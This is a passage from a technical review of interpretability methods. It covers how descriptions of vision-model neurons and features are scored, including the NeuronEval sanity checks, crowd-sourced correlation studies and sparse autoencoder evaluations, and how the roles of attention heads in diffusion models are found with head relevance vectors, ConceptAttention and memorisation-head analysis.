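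A second approach, from Network Dissection, uses IoU to measure the overlap between the image regions where a head or feature is active and the regions labelled with the concept. This penalises descriptions that are too broad or too narrow, but it needs outlines of every concept, drawn by people or by a segmentation model, which makes its own mistakes. In a ViT-L, the map for a head has only 16 × 16 patches, which is too coarse to outline an eye or a beak.

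CLIP similarity needs no outlines. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, crop about 30 top images to the relevant region, turn them into vectors with a CLIP-like model, and average the vectors. The fit of a label is then

fit = sim(t, v) − sim(t₀, v)

where v is the average image vector, t is the label's text vector, and t₀ is the vector of the same text template with the label left out. Subtracting the second term removes whatever similarity comes from words like "an image of". The score is cheap, but it again depends on top images alone, and on how well the CLIP-like model recognises the concept.

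The fourth approach generates pictures from the description and measures the component's response. To evaluate labels from SemanticLens, Dreyer and colleagues generated 40 pictures for every label in a list with Stable Diffusion and gave each label d the score

φ(d) = (a(d) − a_min) / (a_max − a_min)

Here a(d) is the neuron's average activation on the pictures for d, and a_min and a_max are the lowest and highest averages across all labels in the list. The label with the highest average always gets 1, even if the neuron barely responds to it.

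The scale can also mislead in early layers. With ImageNet class names as the list of possible labels, labels from SemanticLens averaged 0.754 in the last block of a ResNet-50, and random labels averaged 0.055. In the first block, SemanticLens scored 0.577, but random labels scored nearly as high, at 0.482. Dreyer and colleagues suspect that the labels don't suit these early neurons. The neurons then respond to all the labels about equally, and the formula stretches the small differences over the full range from 0 to 1.

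Scoring with generated pictures also favours narrow descriptions, because the pictures show how the component responds when a description applies, but not which other images activate it. If a generator drew the same mix of birds as the example dataset, the average activation would be 10 for "heron", 7 for "wading bird" and 1.75 for "bird". On a list of these three, φ would be 1 for "heron" and only 0.64 for "wading bird", the correct description.

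CoSy, a benchmark from 2024, has the same weakness, since both of its scores would rank "heron" first here. According to *LINE* (2026), the scores compare activations on generated pictures with activations on ordinary photographs. One is the AUC, which Ferrando and colleagues also used for their steered descriptions. The other is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation for the photographs.

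### Two sanity checks for metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues fitted 19 earlier evaluation methods into one framework, NeuronEval, and put 18 metrics through two tests. Both start from the correct labels for a neuron, meaning a list of which images contain its concept:

- The *Missing Labels Test* deletes a random half of the positive labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow.
- The *Extra Labels Test* adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad.

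A reliable metric should give the altered labels a lower score. In each test, the researchers required the score to drop by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. They used real neurons from vision and language models as well as simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. The table gives the share of real neurons whose score dropped.

| Metric | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled | Result |
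|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| AUC, as CoSy uses it | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fails |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |
| Correlation on top and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passes |
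| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Passes |
| Correlation on all images | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. The measure behind CLIP-Dissect, a form of mutual information, passed with some settings and failed with others.

Most failures come from rare concepts. If a feature is active on one image in 1,000, a description that matches no images is 99.9% accurate. Sparse autoencoder features are rarely active by design, so this matters more for them than for ordinary neurons.

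The two rows for correlation show that a good metric can fail on a bad sample. "Top and random" means that half the images come from the very top of the range and half from anywhere in it. In the wading-bird example, 25 random images would include only about four birds of other kinds, so "bird" would be right for roughly 46 of the 50 images. Bills and colleagues scored GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons on samples like this. Oikarinen and colleagues think this sampling explains why some of those explanations scored very high but did poorly in the outside evaluation.

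The tests use random subsets and supersets, whereas real mistakes are usually related in meaning to the correct description, such as "animal" for "dog". Repeating the Extra Labels Test with real broader categories gave essentially the same results. Even so, passing these tests is only a minimum requirement for a metric. The researchers also took neurons whose concept is known, such as those in a classifier's last layer, and checked whether each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, with 0.88 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity with 0.87 and AUPRC with 0.84, while recall scored 0.67. One drawback of cosine similarity is that it changes with a neuron's average activation.

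### The crowd-sourced comparison of methods

Using people to measure correlation over a whole dataset is expensive because someone must judge whether the description fits each image. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that evaluating one description of one neuron costs about $600 with three raters per image, and they find two ways to reduce this cost.

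The first is importance sampling. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, estimates which images contain the concept, and images are more likely to be selected when both this estimate and the neuron's activation are far from average. Each label then counts in inverse proportion to its image's chance of selection, which corrects for the uneven sampling. This gave the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels.

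The second way to reduce the number of ratings is to account for raters' mistakes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were wrong 13% of the time on images with clear concepts such as lizards. At that rate, most positive ratings for a rare concept would be wrong. If 10 images in 1,000 show a lizard, a single rater would mark about 9 of them correctly and about 129 others by mistake. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the answers with a prior probability. With a prior of 1%, two "yes" answers raise the probability of a lizard to only 31%. With a prior of 50% from SigLIP, the same two answers raise it to 98%. Using SigLIP's estimates as priors reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

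Together, these steps cut the study's cost from $108,000 to $720. The study covered 100 random neurons from a late layer of each of two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B-16. For each neuron, two raters per image judged 90 images against each of five descriptions. The table gives the average correlation, first with a flat prior of 1% and then with SigLIP's estimates as priors.

| Method | ResNet-50, flat prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, flat prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
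|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. The method normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", but in this study it could use only one concept per neuron, like the other methods. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, the two methods that use language models to write descriptions, did no better overall than INVERT, which picks the class label that best separates a neuron's high activations from its low ones.

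Only an automatic version of the test, in which SigLIP replaced the raters, included full weighted sums. For the ViT, sums averaging about two concepts scored 0.349, compared with 0.297 for Linear Explanations limited to one concept, 0.150 for MAIA and 0.105 for Describe-and-Dissect. A sum is harder to read, but it can describe a neuron that responds to several things.

Oikarinen and colleagues give two reasons why language-model methods score poorly. The methods rely mainly on the highest activations, so their descriptions are too specific for the rest of the range. The descriptions also vary more in quality, and a few very poor ones lower the average. The researchers expect these methods to do better on sparse autoencoder features, which should be easier to describe from the most activating images alone.

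The size of the lead deserves some caution because Linear Explanations used SigLIP to choose its concepts, and its lead is larger where SigLIP also supplies the priors. With flat priors, it leads the runner-up by 0.02 on the ResNet and 0.03 on the ViT, less than twice the standard error of either score. It is also the only one of the five methods designed to fit the full range of activations, which the test measures. No method did well in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.238 accounts for about 6% of the variation in activation, although noise in the ratings probably lowers all the scores.

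In the ViT's last layer, only the class token affects the prediction, so the researchers used its activations alone, which give one number per image and no map of active regions. Network Dissection, MILAN and two related methods are designed to use such a map, so the researchers copied the single number to every position. They note that this isn't the intended use and may partly explain the poor results on the ViT. MILAN's automatic score fell from 0.092 on the ResNet to 0.019 on the ViT. These methods did not reach the crowd-sourced round, so this problem doesn't affect its ranking. A CLIP head does have a patch map, so the methods needn't have the same problem there.

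The study also covers only late layers of two classifiers. Its raters were not experts, so they may have favoured simple descriptions over ones that need specialist knowledge.

### Judging CLIP with CLIP

When CLIP is used both to choose a description and to score it, the same error can affect both steps. For example, if CLIP embeds pictures of the written word "goose" near pictures of geese, a head that responds to letters may be described as "goose", and that description may then score well on the head's top images. The problem is worst when the component is part of the same CLIP model, because the score then depends on the weights under study.

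In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu and colleagues tested a score of this kind, the Clarity Score, in which low similarity between a head's top images is taken as a sign that the head responds to text. They added different kinds of overlay to 2,500 images and, for each kind, ranked the late heads of two CLIP models by the score. They compared each ranking with the heads' actual effects, measuring each head's effect by how much accuracy on attacked images recovered when they suppressed only that head. The table gives the rank correlations for scores calculated in CLIP's space and in the space of DINOv2, a vision model trained without text.

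| Overlay | CLIP space, ViT-B-16 | CLIP space, ViT-H-14 | DINOv2 space, ViT-B-16 | DINOv2 space, ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.611 | 0.280 | 0.522 | 0.206 |
| One repeated word | 0.479 | 0.135 | 0.590 | 0.230 |
| Words from a set of 5 | 0.166 | 0.000 | 0.592 | 0.284 |
| Words from a set of 100 | 0.329 | 0.190 | 0.480 | 0.306 |
| Scrambled letters | 0.528 | 0.401 | 0.700 | 0.313 |
| Shape without text | 0.610 | 0.251 | 0.555 | 0.177 |

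When the images contained only five different words, the CLIP-based ranking became nearly useless for ViT-B-16 and entirely useless for ViT-H-14. The top images of a text-reading component then often share a word, and CLIP places pictures with the same word close together, so the component looks as if it responds to one kind of object. DINOv2 received the same top images but doesn't group them by word. Scrambled letters didn't degrade the ranking in this way, which fits this explanation.

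On images without an overlay, the CLIP-based ranking was slightly more accurate than the DINOv2-based one for both models, and for ViT-H-14 none of the correlations was high. The test also covers only how similar the images are, not whether a sentence describes them. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so it can't score a sentence directly, but it could compare a head's top images with labelled photographs of the concept. This would replace CLIP at the step where the circularity arises.

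### Are the features themselves interpretable?

A low score may mean that the description is poor or that no description fits the component well. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to produce features that are easy to describe, but results from 2026 are mixed on whether they do.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the scoring method of Bills and colleagues to images. They cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid and used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to caption every square. They gave the language model Gemma the captions and activations for five top images, and it generated a description. Gemma then used the description to predict the activations on five other top images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

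They tried three kinds of SAE on three vision models and three datasets. All 27 combinations reconstructed the original activations well, explaining 89% to 99% of the variance, but their average description scores ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. Other popular interpretability measures didn't agree with this score, and mostly didn't agree with each other. In one combination, randomly shuffling the captions lowered the score from 0.35 to about zero, so the descriptions do carry information.

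A weak caption can lower these scores even if the feature is clear, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge. The scores may also be too high for overly broad descriptions, because the top-and-random sample is the kind that failed the Extra Labels Test, though the inactive squares within the top images provide some protection. In a small survey, human scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the automatic ones, but the survey covered only two features and 14 usable images, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

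Even an accurate description does not prove that training found a feature the model uses, because a partly random direction can also have an accurate description. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on language models while keeping part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs found only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance. In a smaller comparison on CLIP's ViT-B-32, trained and random SAEs also did not always differ sharply.

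Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, looked for scores that do separate trained from untrained SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2. Only their own two passed. The first matches features to attributes that people have labelled, such as a striped belly. Since an SAE may split one attribute over several features, the method builds a small group:

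1. It picks the feature that best matches the attribute's labels.
2. It sets aside the images which that feature covers and picks the feature that best matches the remaining ones.
3. It stops when another feature no longer raises the group's F1 score, counting the group as active whenever any member is.

Klotz and colleagues then subtract the score an untrained SAE gets in the same way. This matters because a larger SAE has more candidates and so produces better matches by luck.

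Their second score uses pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain belly and a striped one. When the belly changes from plain to striped, features matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. A feature that only correlates with striped bellies, perhaps because it responds to a habitat, should not change. Larger SAEs matched the labels better but tended to do worse on the image pairs, so Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes.

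The choice of vision model matters too. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, people had more trouble with CLIP's features than with those of models trained on labelled images. Neither poorer reconstruction nor unstable training of the SAEs explains this difference. When the researchers kept only the features that reappeared in a second SAE trained from a different random start, scores changed by at most 0.033, and both label-trained models still scored higher than all four others.

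### A scoring procedure

For one direction in a CLIP head, these results support the following steps:

1. Set aside images for scoring that played no part in writing the description.
2. Sample them from the whole range of responses. Extreme responses can make up more than their share if each answer is weighted to correct for it.
3. Have people, or a vision-language model not built on the CLIP under study, decide whether the description fits each image. Measure their error rate on images with known answers and allow for it.
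4. Report the correlation, with recall and precision beside it to show whether the description is too narrow or too broad. If the direction has two meaningful ends, score a description for each.
5. Score a broader and a narrower version of the description on the same images. If "bird" or "heron" does better than "wading bird", replace it.
6. Run the whole procedure on random directions in the same head, and on descriptions swapped between heads, to see what score chance produces.
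7. Edit images so that only the described property changes, check the edits, and confirm that the response moves the right way.

At the crowd-sourced study's price of $0.72 per description, human ratings would cost about $46 for one direction in each of the 64 late heads of ViT-L, and about $2,950 for all 4,096 directions. The comparisons in steps 5 and 6 would multiply that cost, so a vision-language model could do most of the rating and people could check a sample. Even if a description scores well, ablation is needed to find out whether CLIP relies on the direction for anything.

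## Finding the roles of attention heads in diffusion models

TextSpan and SITH describe a CLIP head by comparing what it writes with the vectors of words. Diffusion models, which generate pictures, also have attention heads, sometimes more than a thousand, but their training doesn't match their internal vectors to captions. Researchers have therefore linked these heads to words mostly by measuring which words a head attends to and then weakening the head to see what disappears from the picture.

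### What happens at each step

Training mixes a clean image z₀ with random noise ε in varying proportions:

z_t = α_t z₀ + σ_t ε

Here t is the timestep, and α_t and σ_t set the amounts of image and noise. The model receives the noisy image z_t, the timestep and the prompt c, and learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes some of it, often 28 or 50 times. Most current models do this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands at the end.

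Removing all the predicted noise at once gives the model's current estimate of the finished picture:

ẑ₀ = (z_t − σ_t · ε_θ(z_t, t, c)) / α_t

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, decoded such estimates from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. At step 6 of 28, many details were still blurred or missing.

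Many models use classifier-free guidance. They run the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and amplify the difference between the two predictions, commonly by a factor of 7.5.

### Cross-attention and joint attention

Older models such as Stable Diffusion v1.4 use a U-Net, a network that processes the image at several resolutions. Text enters through cross-attention layers. Each head in such a layer computes

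M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where Q holds one query vector per image position, K holds one key vector per word of the prompt (strictly, per token), and d is the length of these vectors. Each row of M gives the weights that one image position places on the words, and these weights add up to 1. The head then passes on a weighted average of the words' value vectors. Separate self-attention layers connect image positions with each other. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that cross-attention brings in the content of the prompt, while self-attention has more to do with spatial layout.

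Newer models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 are diffusion transformers. They put text tokens and image tokens into one sequence and use joint attention, in which every token can attend to every other. A head's attention map has four blocks: text to text, text to image, image to text, and image to image. The image-to-text block plays the role of cross-attention, but its weights no longer add to 1, because image tokens also attend to each other. The text vectors also change from layer to layer as they take in information from the image.

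### Which parts of the CLIP method fail

CLIP represents an image as a single vector in the same space as its sentence embeddings, and each attention head's direct contribution is one term in the sum that produces this vector. A diffusion model's network instead predicts noise at every position in the image. Even if a researcher isolated one head's part of that prediction, no text encoder would map "red" or "triangle" into the space of noise predictions.

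Each head also acts at every step. Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 128 cross-attention heads, so generating one picture in 50 steps gives 6,400 combinations of head and step, not counting the second run for guidance. A head's output at step 5 changes the image it receives at step 6, so its contributions don't simply add up to the final picture.

Two parts of the approach still work in diffusion models. Researchers can compare image positions with words directly, using the queries and keys in each cross-attention head. They can also weaken a head, generate the image again from the same starting noise and compare the results.

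### Turning a CLIP head's contribution into a picture

Some image generators take a CLIP image vector as their input. Kandinsky 2.2 is one of them, and its CLIP encoder is a ViT-bigG with 48 layers of 16 heads. Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, used it to draw what individual CLIP heads contribute. Their method, the Diffusion Steering Lens, runs the encoder on a real image and on random noise, and replaces the head's output on the noise with

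x_new = x* + α · (x − x*)

where x is the head's output on the real image, x* is its output on the noise, and α is 100. All later heads and MLP layers keep their outputs from the noise run, which removes the head's indirect effects. The generator then turns the resulting vector into a picture.

An older method, Diffusion Lens, produced similar, uninformative pictures for many heads. The new method produced pictures that resembled the input for several heads, and removing those heads tended to change CLIP's output more. Removing some of them made little difference, which Takatsuki and colleagues attribute to later heads compensating.

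They also pasted an object, such as a flower, onto photographs and used the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT to classify whether the main subject of each head's picture was clearly a flower. Removing the "yes" heads moved CLIP's output back towards that of the original photograph. This worked better than removing the same number of "no" heads from each layer, and nearly as well as choosing heads by their measured effects.

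This is good evidence that a vision-language model can select heads from such pictures, although the experiments used only eight photographs and LLaVA-NeXT was told which object to look for. Multiplying a difference by 100 may change its content, and the generator can draw a definite object from a vague vector. Takatsuki and colleagues left a comparison with text-based descriptions such as TextSpan's to future work. The method describes the heads of the CLIP encoder, so describing the generator's own heads requires a different method.

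### Head Relevance Vectors

Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, scored all 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion v1.4 for 34 visual concepts, including colour, animals, material and weather. They drew up the list with GPT-4o, which also supplied ten words for each concept. The scoring works as follows:

1. Generate 2,100 images, 1,000 of them from ImageNet class names and the rest from prompts that people had shared online.
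2. At every step and in every head, pick one word at random for each concept, such as "white" for colour and "horse" for animals.
3. Convert the 34 words into keys with CLIP's text encoder and the head's own key matrix, and compute the attention that the image's queries would give them.
4. Average the attention over all image positions. The concept with the highest average gets one point for that head.

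A concept's Head Relevance Vector (HRV) lists its points for all 128 heads, rescaled to add up to 128 so that the average entry is 1. The 34 words are used only to measure the heads and don't affect the picture.

Each head contributes 105,000 points (2,100 images × 50 steps), and each point goes to the concept with the highest attention value. Counting only the top concept prevents some heads from dominating the scores, because raw attention values are about eight times larger in some heads than in others. But it also ignores how far the top concept is ahead of the rest. Even a head that responds to none of the 34 concepts adds a point to one of them every time.

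The scores vary little over the 50 steps. When Park and colleagues computed a separate vector for each concept at each step, the 1,700 vectors grouped clearly by concept and hardly at all by step. So using one set of scores per head seems reasonable, at least in this model.

### Weakening heads in order

To test the scores, Park and colleagues multiplied a head's attention to the content words of the prompt by −2 at every step. They weakened one head after another in this way, starting with either the most or the least relevant heads for a concept. For an object made of copper, weakening the 11 most relevant heads for material removed the look of copper. When they started with the least relevant heads, the copper remained visible until they had weakened 71. "Copper" wasn't among the ten words used for scoring, so the result doesn't depend on that exact word.

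They also used CLIP to track how well the pictures matched the concept. The area between the curves for the two orders measures how much the order matters. The table compares this area with the area for three random orders and their reversals.

| Concept | Ordered by relevance | Random, average | Random, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 6.63 | 1.86 | 5.85 |
| Geometric patterns | 14.75 | 0.27 | 4.29 |
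| Furniture | 14.42 | 1.96 | 8.38 |
| Image style | 9.46 | −0.50 | 2.20 |
| Colour | 7.33 | 0.04 | 5.33 |
| Animals | 8.13 | 0.10 | 3.02 |

The relevance order did better than all three random orders for every concept, though only narrowly for material. Three is a small sample given how much the random orders vary.

Two examples in SDXL, a larger model with 1,300 cross-attention heads, are the best evidence that weakening the heads for one concept leaves other concepts in the image. For the prompt "a plastic car melting", weakening the heads for physical and chemical processes removed the melting before the car, and weakening the vehicle heads removed the car first. For "a metal chair rusting", the rust disappeared while the metal remained. Repeating this over many prompts would be a strong test of the heads' roles.

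The test failed for some concepts. SDXL often couldn't draw the right number of objects or the requested lighting, so weakening heads revealed little about either. It drew facial expressions correctly, but the order of weakening the heads made no clear difference. Park and colleagues suspect that the ten words for facial expressions were too broad.

### Ambiguous words, edits and missing objects

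Park and colleagues also used the scores to correct pictures. Asked for "A vase in lavender color", Stable Diffusion often adds the plant. To prevent this, they multiply the attention to "lavender" in head h by

r_h = 2 · HRV_colour(h) − HRV_plants(h)

If a head scores 3 for colour and 0.5 for plants, its attention to the word is multiplied by 5.5, and if the scores are reversed, it is multiplied by −2. Human raters judged 100 pictures from ten ambiguous prompts, and the correction reduced the share showing the wrong meaning from 63.0% to 15.9%. The researchers chose prompts that the model often got wrong and picked the two concepts for each prompt by hand. For "A single rusted nut", the correction removed the food but didn't produce the metal part.

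For image editing, they strengthened the heads related to the property being changed. Raters preferred the results to those of the next-best method by 2.39 to 1 for artistic style and 2.53 to 1 for weather. Some of this gain may have come from another change in the new method, which stopped the original picture's attention maps from overriding the edited word.

The gains on missing objects were smaller. Stable Diffusion often leaves out one of two animals in a prompt, and an existing method, Attend-and-Excite, reduces the problem. Adding the head scores to Attend-and-Excite raised its results on three similarity measures by 3.0% to 6.3% for pairs of animals, and by 2.3% to 5.1% when each animal also had a colour.

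All of these applications start from a concept someone has already named, because HRVs measure how heads relate to known concepts and can't discover new ones. If a head specialised in reflections, its points would go to the closest concepts on the list, such as lighting or material. Adding a 35th concept, tableware, barely changed the other 34 vectors. This makes the list easy to extend, but it also means the existing scores gave no obvious sign that tableware was missing.

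### Choosing heads for attention maps

If the HRV scores identify the right heads for a concept, those heads should also attend to the part of the picture that shows it. DAAM, a common way to show which parts of a picture a word affects, averages the word's attention maps over all heads and steps. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026) averages only the maps from the 30 heads with the highest HRV scores for animals. It tests this on 100 generated animal pictures, using outlines from a segmentation model as the correct answer. The table gives the average overlap (IoU) at three thresholds for counting a region as part of the animal.

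| Threshold | All 128 heads (DAAM) | 30 most relevant | 30 least relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.749 | 0.770 | 0.665 |
| 0.4 | 0.754 | 0.777 | 0.617 |
| 0.5 | 0.626 | 0.679 | 0.465 |

The difference between the most and least relevant heads supports the scores. The advantage over DAAM is less certain, because the researchers used the same benchmark to choose the number of heads (30). With 20 heads, the method did worse than DAAM at every threshold.

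A single example shows the heads' roles more clearly. Given a prompt about a mouse and other office objects on a desk, the model drew both a live mouse and a computer mouse. For the word "mouse", the animal heads highlighted only the live mouse, and the electronics heads highlighted only the computer mouse. Since the word and picture were the same, the difference must come from the heads. Animals were the only concept measured over many pictures, and Stable Diffusion v1.4 was the only model tested.

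### ConceptAttention in diffusion transformers

Adding a word to a diffusion transformer's prompt to measure attention to it would change the picture. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral et al., 2025) avoids this by sending extra words, such as "cat" and "sky", through the network alongside the prompt. At each layer, these words receive information from the image and from each other, using the weights that normally process the prompt. No information passes from them to the image or the prompt, so the picture stays the same.

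The method then compares the attention outputs of image patches with those of the words:

map = softmax(o_x · o_c)

where o_x is the output for a patch and o_c is the output for a word. On real photographs with outlined objects, maps from FLUX reached a mean IoU of 71.0%. FLUX's raw cross-attention reached 59.9%, DAAM on SDXL 64.6%, and TextSpan's patch maps from CLIP 54.5%. On photographs with several kinds of object, ConceptAttention scored 51.4% and TextSpan 38.1%. Each photograph's word list contained the correct class and a few background words, so this measures how well the method locates a named object.

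Helbling and colleagues combine the heads in each layer, so their results don't assign roles to individual heads. Extending their method to heads looks simple, since a layer's attention output is the heads' outputs joined end to end. The inner product o_x · o_c is therefore a sum with one term per head, and each term could serve as that head's score for the word, though this would still need testing. Heads do seem to differ. *Seg4Diff* (2025) found that individual heads in one layer of such a model attended to different parts of the region that a word described.

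### Heads sensitive to risky content

*What Concepts Lie Within?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores individual heads in the diffusion transformer FLUX.1-dev, which has 57 blocks of 24 heads, or 1,368 in total. A head's sensitivity to a word is the average attention the word receives from the 5% of image tokens that attend to it most. Averaging over the whole image would hide words that affect only a small area.

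Across 1,500 prompts about 100 kinds of object, the most sensitive 5% of heads accounted for 78.2% of the total sensitivity. For one prompt with the word "nude", blocking attention to that word in the top 5% of heads removed the nudity from the image. Blocking it in the least sensitive 99% did not, even though that left only about 14 heads able to attend to the word. The example is striking, but blocking the top heads also removed the most attention. A fairer comparison would remove equal amounts of attention from different heads.

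The sensitivities of all 1,368 heads form a pattern for each word. A simple classifier that matched each pattern to the most similar known one identified the right object class 98.73% of the time. This shows that the patterns are distinctive, but it doesn't show that any one head has a role a person could name.

Zhang and colleagues used the patterns to detect risky words and reduce attention to them. This cut sexual images to 45.9% of the original number, compared with 61.3% for the best earlier defence. It cut images of weapons to 35.2% and of drugs to 22.7%, while no earlier method got either below 78%. On one set of adversarial prompts, however, 69.2% remained, compared with 32.2% for a plain keyword filter.

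### Memorisation in a few heads

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, looked for the heads responsible without using a concept list. They scored each cross-attention head by how much its attention map changes when the prompt is present:

S = 1 − cos(A_prompt, A_empty)

where the two maps come from the two runs that guidance already requires. For prompts that trigger memorised images, a few heads in the first four layers scored far above the rest. Weakening the three highest-scoring heads in a layer reduced copying most, weakening three random heads reduced it moderately, and weakening the three lowest had almost no effect.

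Their final method removes only the part of a head's output that depends on the prompt. The table shows the results of applying it to the top heads in different groups of layers. Copying is the picture's similarity to the training image, and the match is its CLIP similarity to the prompt.

| Layers treated | Copying, SD v1.4 | Match, SD v1.4 | Copying, SD v2.0 | Match, SD v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
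| None | 0.512 | 0.301 | 0.631 | 0.295 |
| 0–3 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.266 | 0.273 |
| 4–7 | 0.426 | 0.269 | 0.398 | 0.267 |
| 8–11 | 0.441 | 0.293 | 0.617 | 0.259 |
| 12–15 | 0.396 | 0.297 | 0.626 | 0.292 |

In v1.4, treating layers 0 to 3 changed 12 of the 128 heads. The same treatment left the match on ordinary prompts almost unchanged (0.339 before and after). Part of the early layers' advantage may come from their position, since a change there passes through all later layers.

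The method selects heads separately for each prompt, so "a few heads" doesn't mean the model has one fixed set for memorisation. The evidence for newer models is also limited, because only 32 of the 500 memorised prompts still produced clear copies in Stable Diffusion 3. The method reduced copying there from 0.337 to 0.222.

### When attention is a poor guide

Most of these scores assume that a head matters for a word if the image attends to that word through it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, found that this assumption can be wrong. They studied Qwen-Image, whose text encoder is a vision-language model that wraps each prompt in chat-message formatting. On short prompts, 76% of the image's attention to text went to five formatting tokens that contained almost no information about the prompt.

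Their interventions suggest an explanation in which the first layer copies the meaning of the prompt into the image tokens, the formatting tokens pick up the object's identity from the image tokens, and later layers read it from the formatting tokens. Li and colleagues then removed the quarter of heads that attended most to the prompt's own words. Accuracy on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their prompts, fell by only 1.4 points. They removed these heads only in the late steps, when much of the picture may already be settled, but a ranking by attention would still have put them at the top.

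This is consistent with the results on risky content. Zhang and colleagues' defence also worked on Qwen-Image, but it can reduce attention to a word in every layer, including the first, where the prompt enters the image.

Inferring a head's role from its attention maps calls for caution in video models too. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026) distinguishes heads for motion from heads for spatial structure, partly by the shapes of their attention maps. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) treats roles inferred from such shapes only as hypotheses, because the shapes don't show what later layers do with the information.

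### Asking a language model about activations

Yamamoto and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions about a diffusion model's activations. They generated 500,000 images, saved the activations during generation, and had a vision-language model write roughly 2.5 million question-answer pairs. Some questions concerned details that the prompt didn't specify, such as the colour of a letter A when the prompt only asked for a capital letter. The Llama model learned to answer from the activations alone.

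It did better than a larger vision-language model that looked at the unfinished picture, especially at early steps. Its accuracy was low without activations or with activations from other pictures, so its answers depended on the activations it was given. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were fairly readable at step 6, while textures, clothing and colours became much more readable later. Heads may keep the same roles throughout, as the HRV results suggest, but a test at a single step could miss what they do.

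The trained model can also help to locate components. A person names an attribute in words, and attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the model's answer about that attribute. Changing the top-ranked components changed the attribute in the pictures. This is the closest existing work to finding roles automatically in diffusion models, but a person still has to choose the attribute.

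### A proposal for revising the concept list

GPT-4o has already helped supply a concept list for HRVs. Park and colleagues also found that a language model could identify the ambiguous word in a prompt and choose the two concepts needed to correct it. No published study appears to have let a language model revise the list after seeing how the heads behave, so the procedure below is a proposal.

A language model would first write a longer list of concepts, with broader and narrower versions of each. The scoring would record each head's highest-scoring concept and its margin, to show which heads have no clear preference. For each of those heads, a vision-language model would receive images that produced strong and weak responses, with the attended regions marked, and suggest what separates them, perhaps "reflections". The language model would turn the suggestion into ten words, and the scoring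 would run again. Every version of the list could use the same 2,100 images and starting noise, because the words used for scoring don't affect the images.

A new concept should then pass the same controlled tests as the role of a CLIP head. If the concept is reflections, weakening its top heads should remove reflections from new pictures but leave the objects and colours largely intact. Some test words should be absent from the scoring list, as "copper" was. A vision-language model not built on CLIP could judge the pictures, because Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder.

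The language model should also receive the failures as input. "Reflections" is too narrow a concept if weakening the heads removes every shiny surface, and too broad if it removes only mirrors. If no wording fits, smaller units such as sparse autoencoder features may be easier to label.

For diffusion transformers, attribution patching is probably a better first way to rank heads than attention to words. It could produce a shortlist of heads for each proposed concept, and weakening those heads one group at a time would show whether the estimates are accurate.

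## Labelling the internal features of diffusion models automatically

Scoring a diffusion model's attention heads requires a list of concepts drawn up in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features without such a list, so someone has to work out afterwards what they represent. One SAE can produce tens of thousands of features, so people can label only a small share of them by hand.

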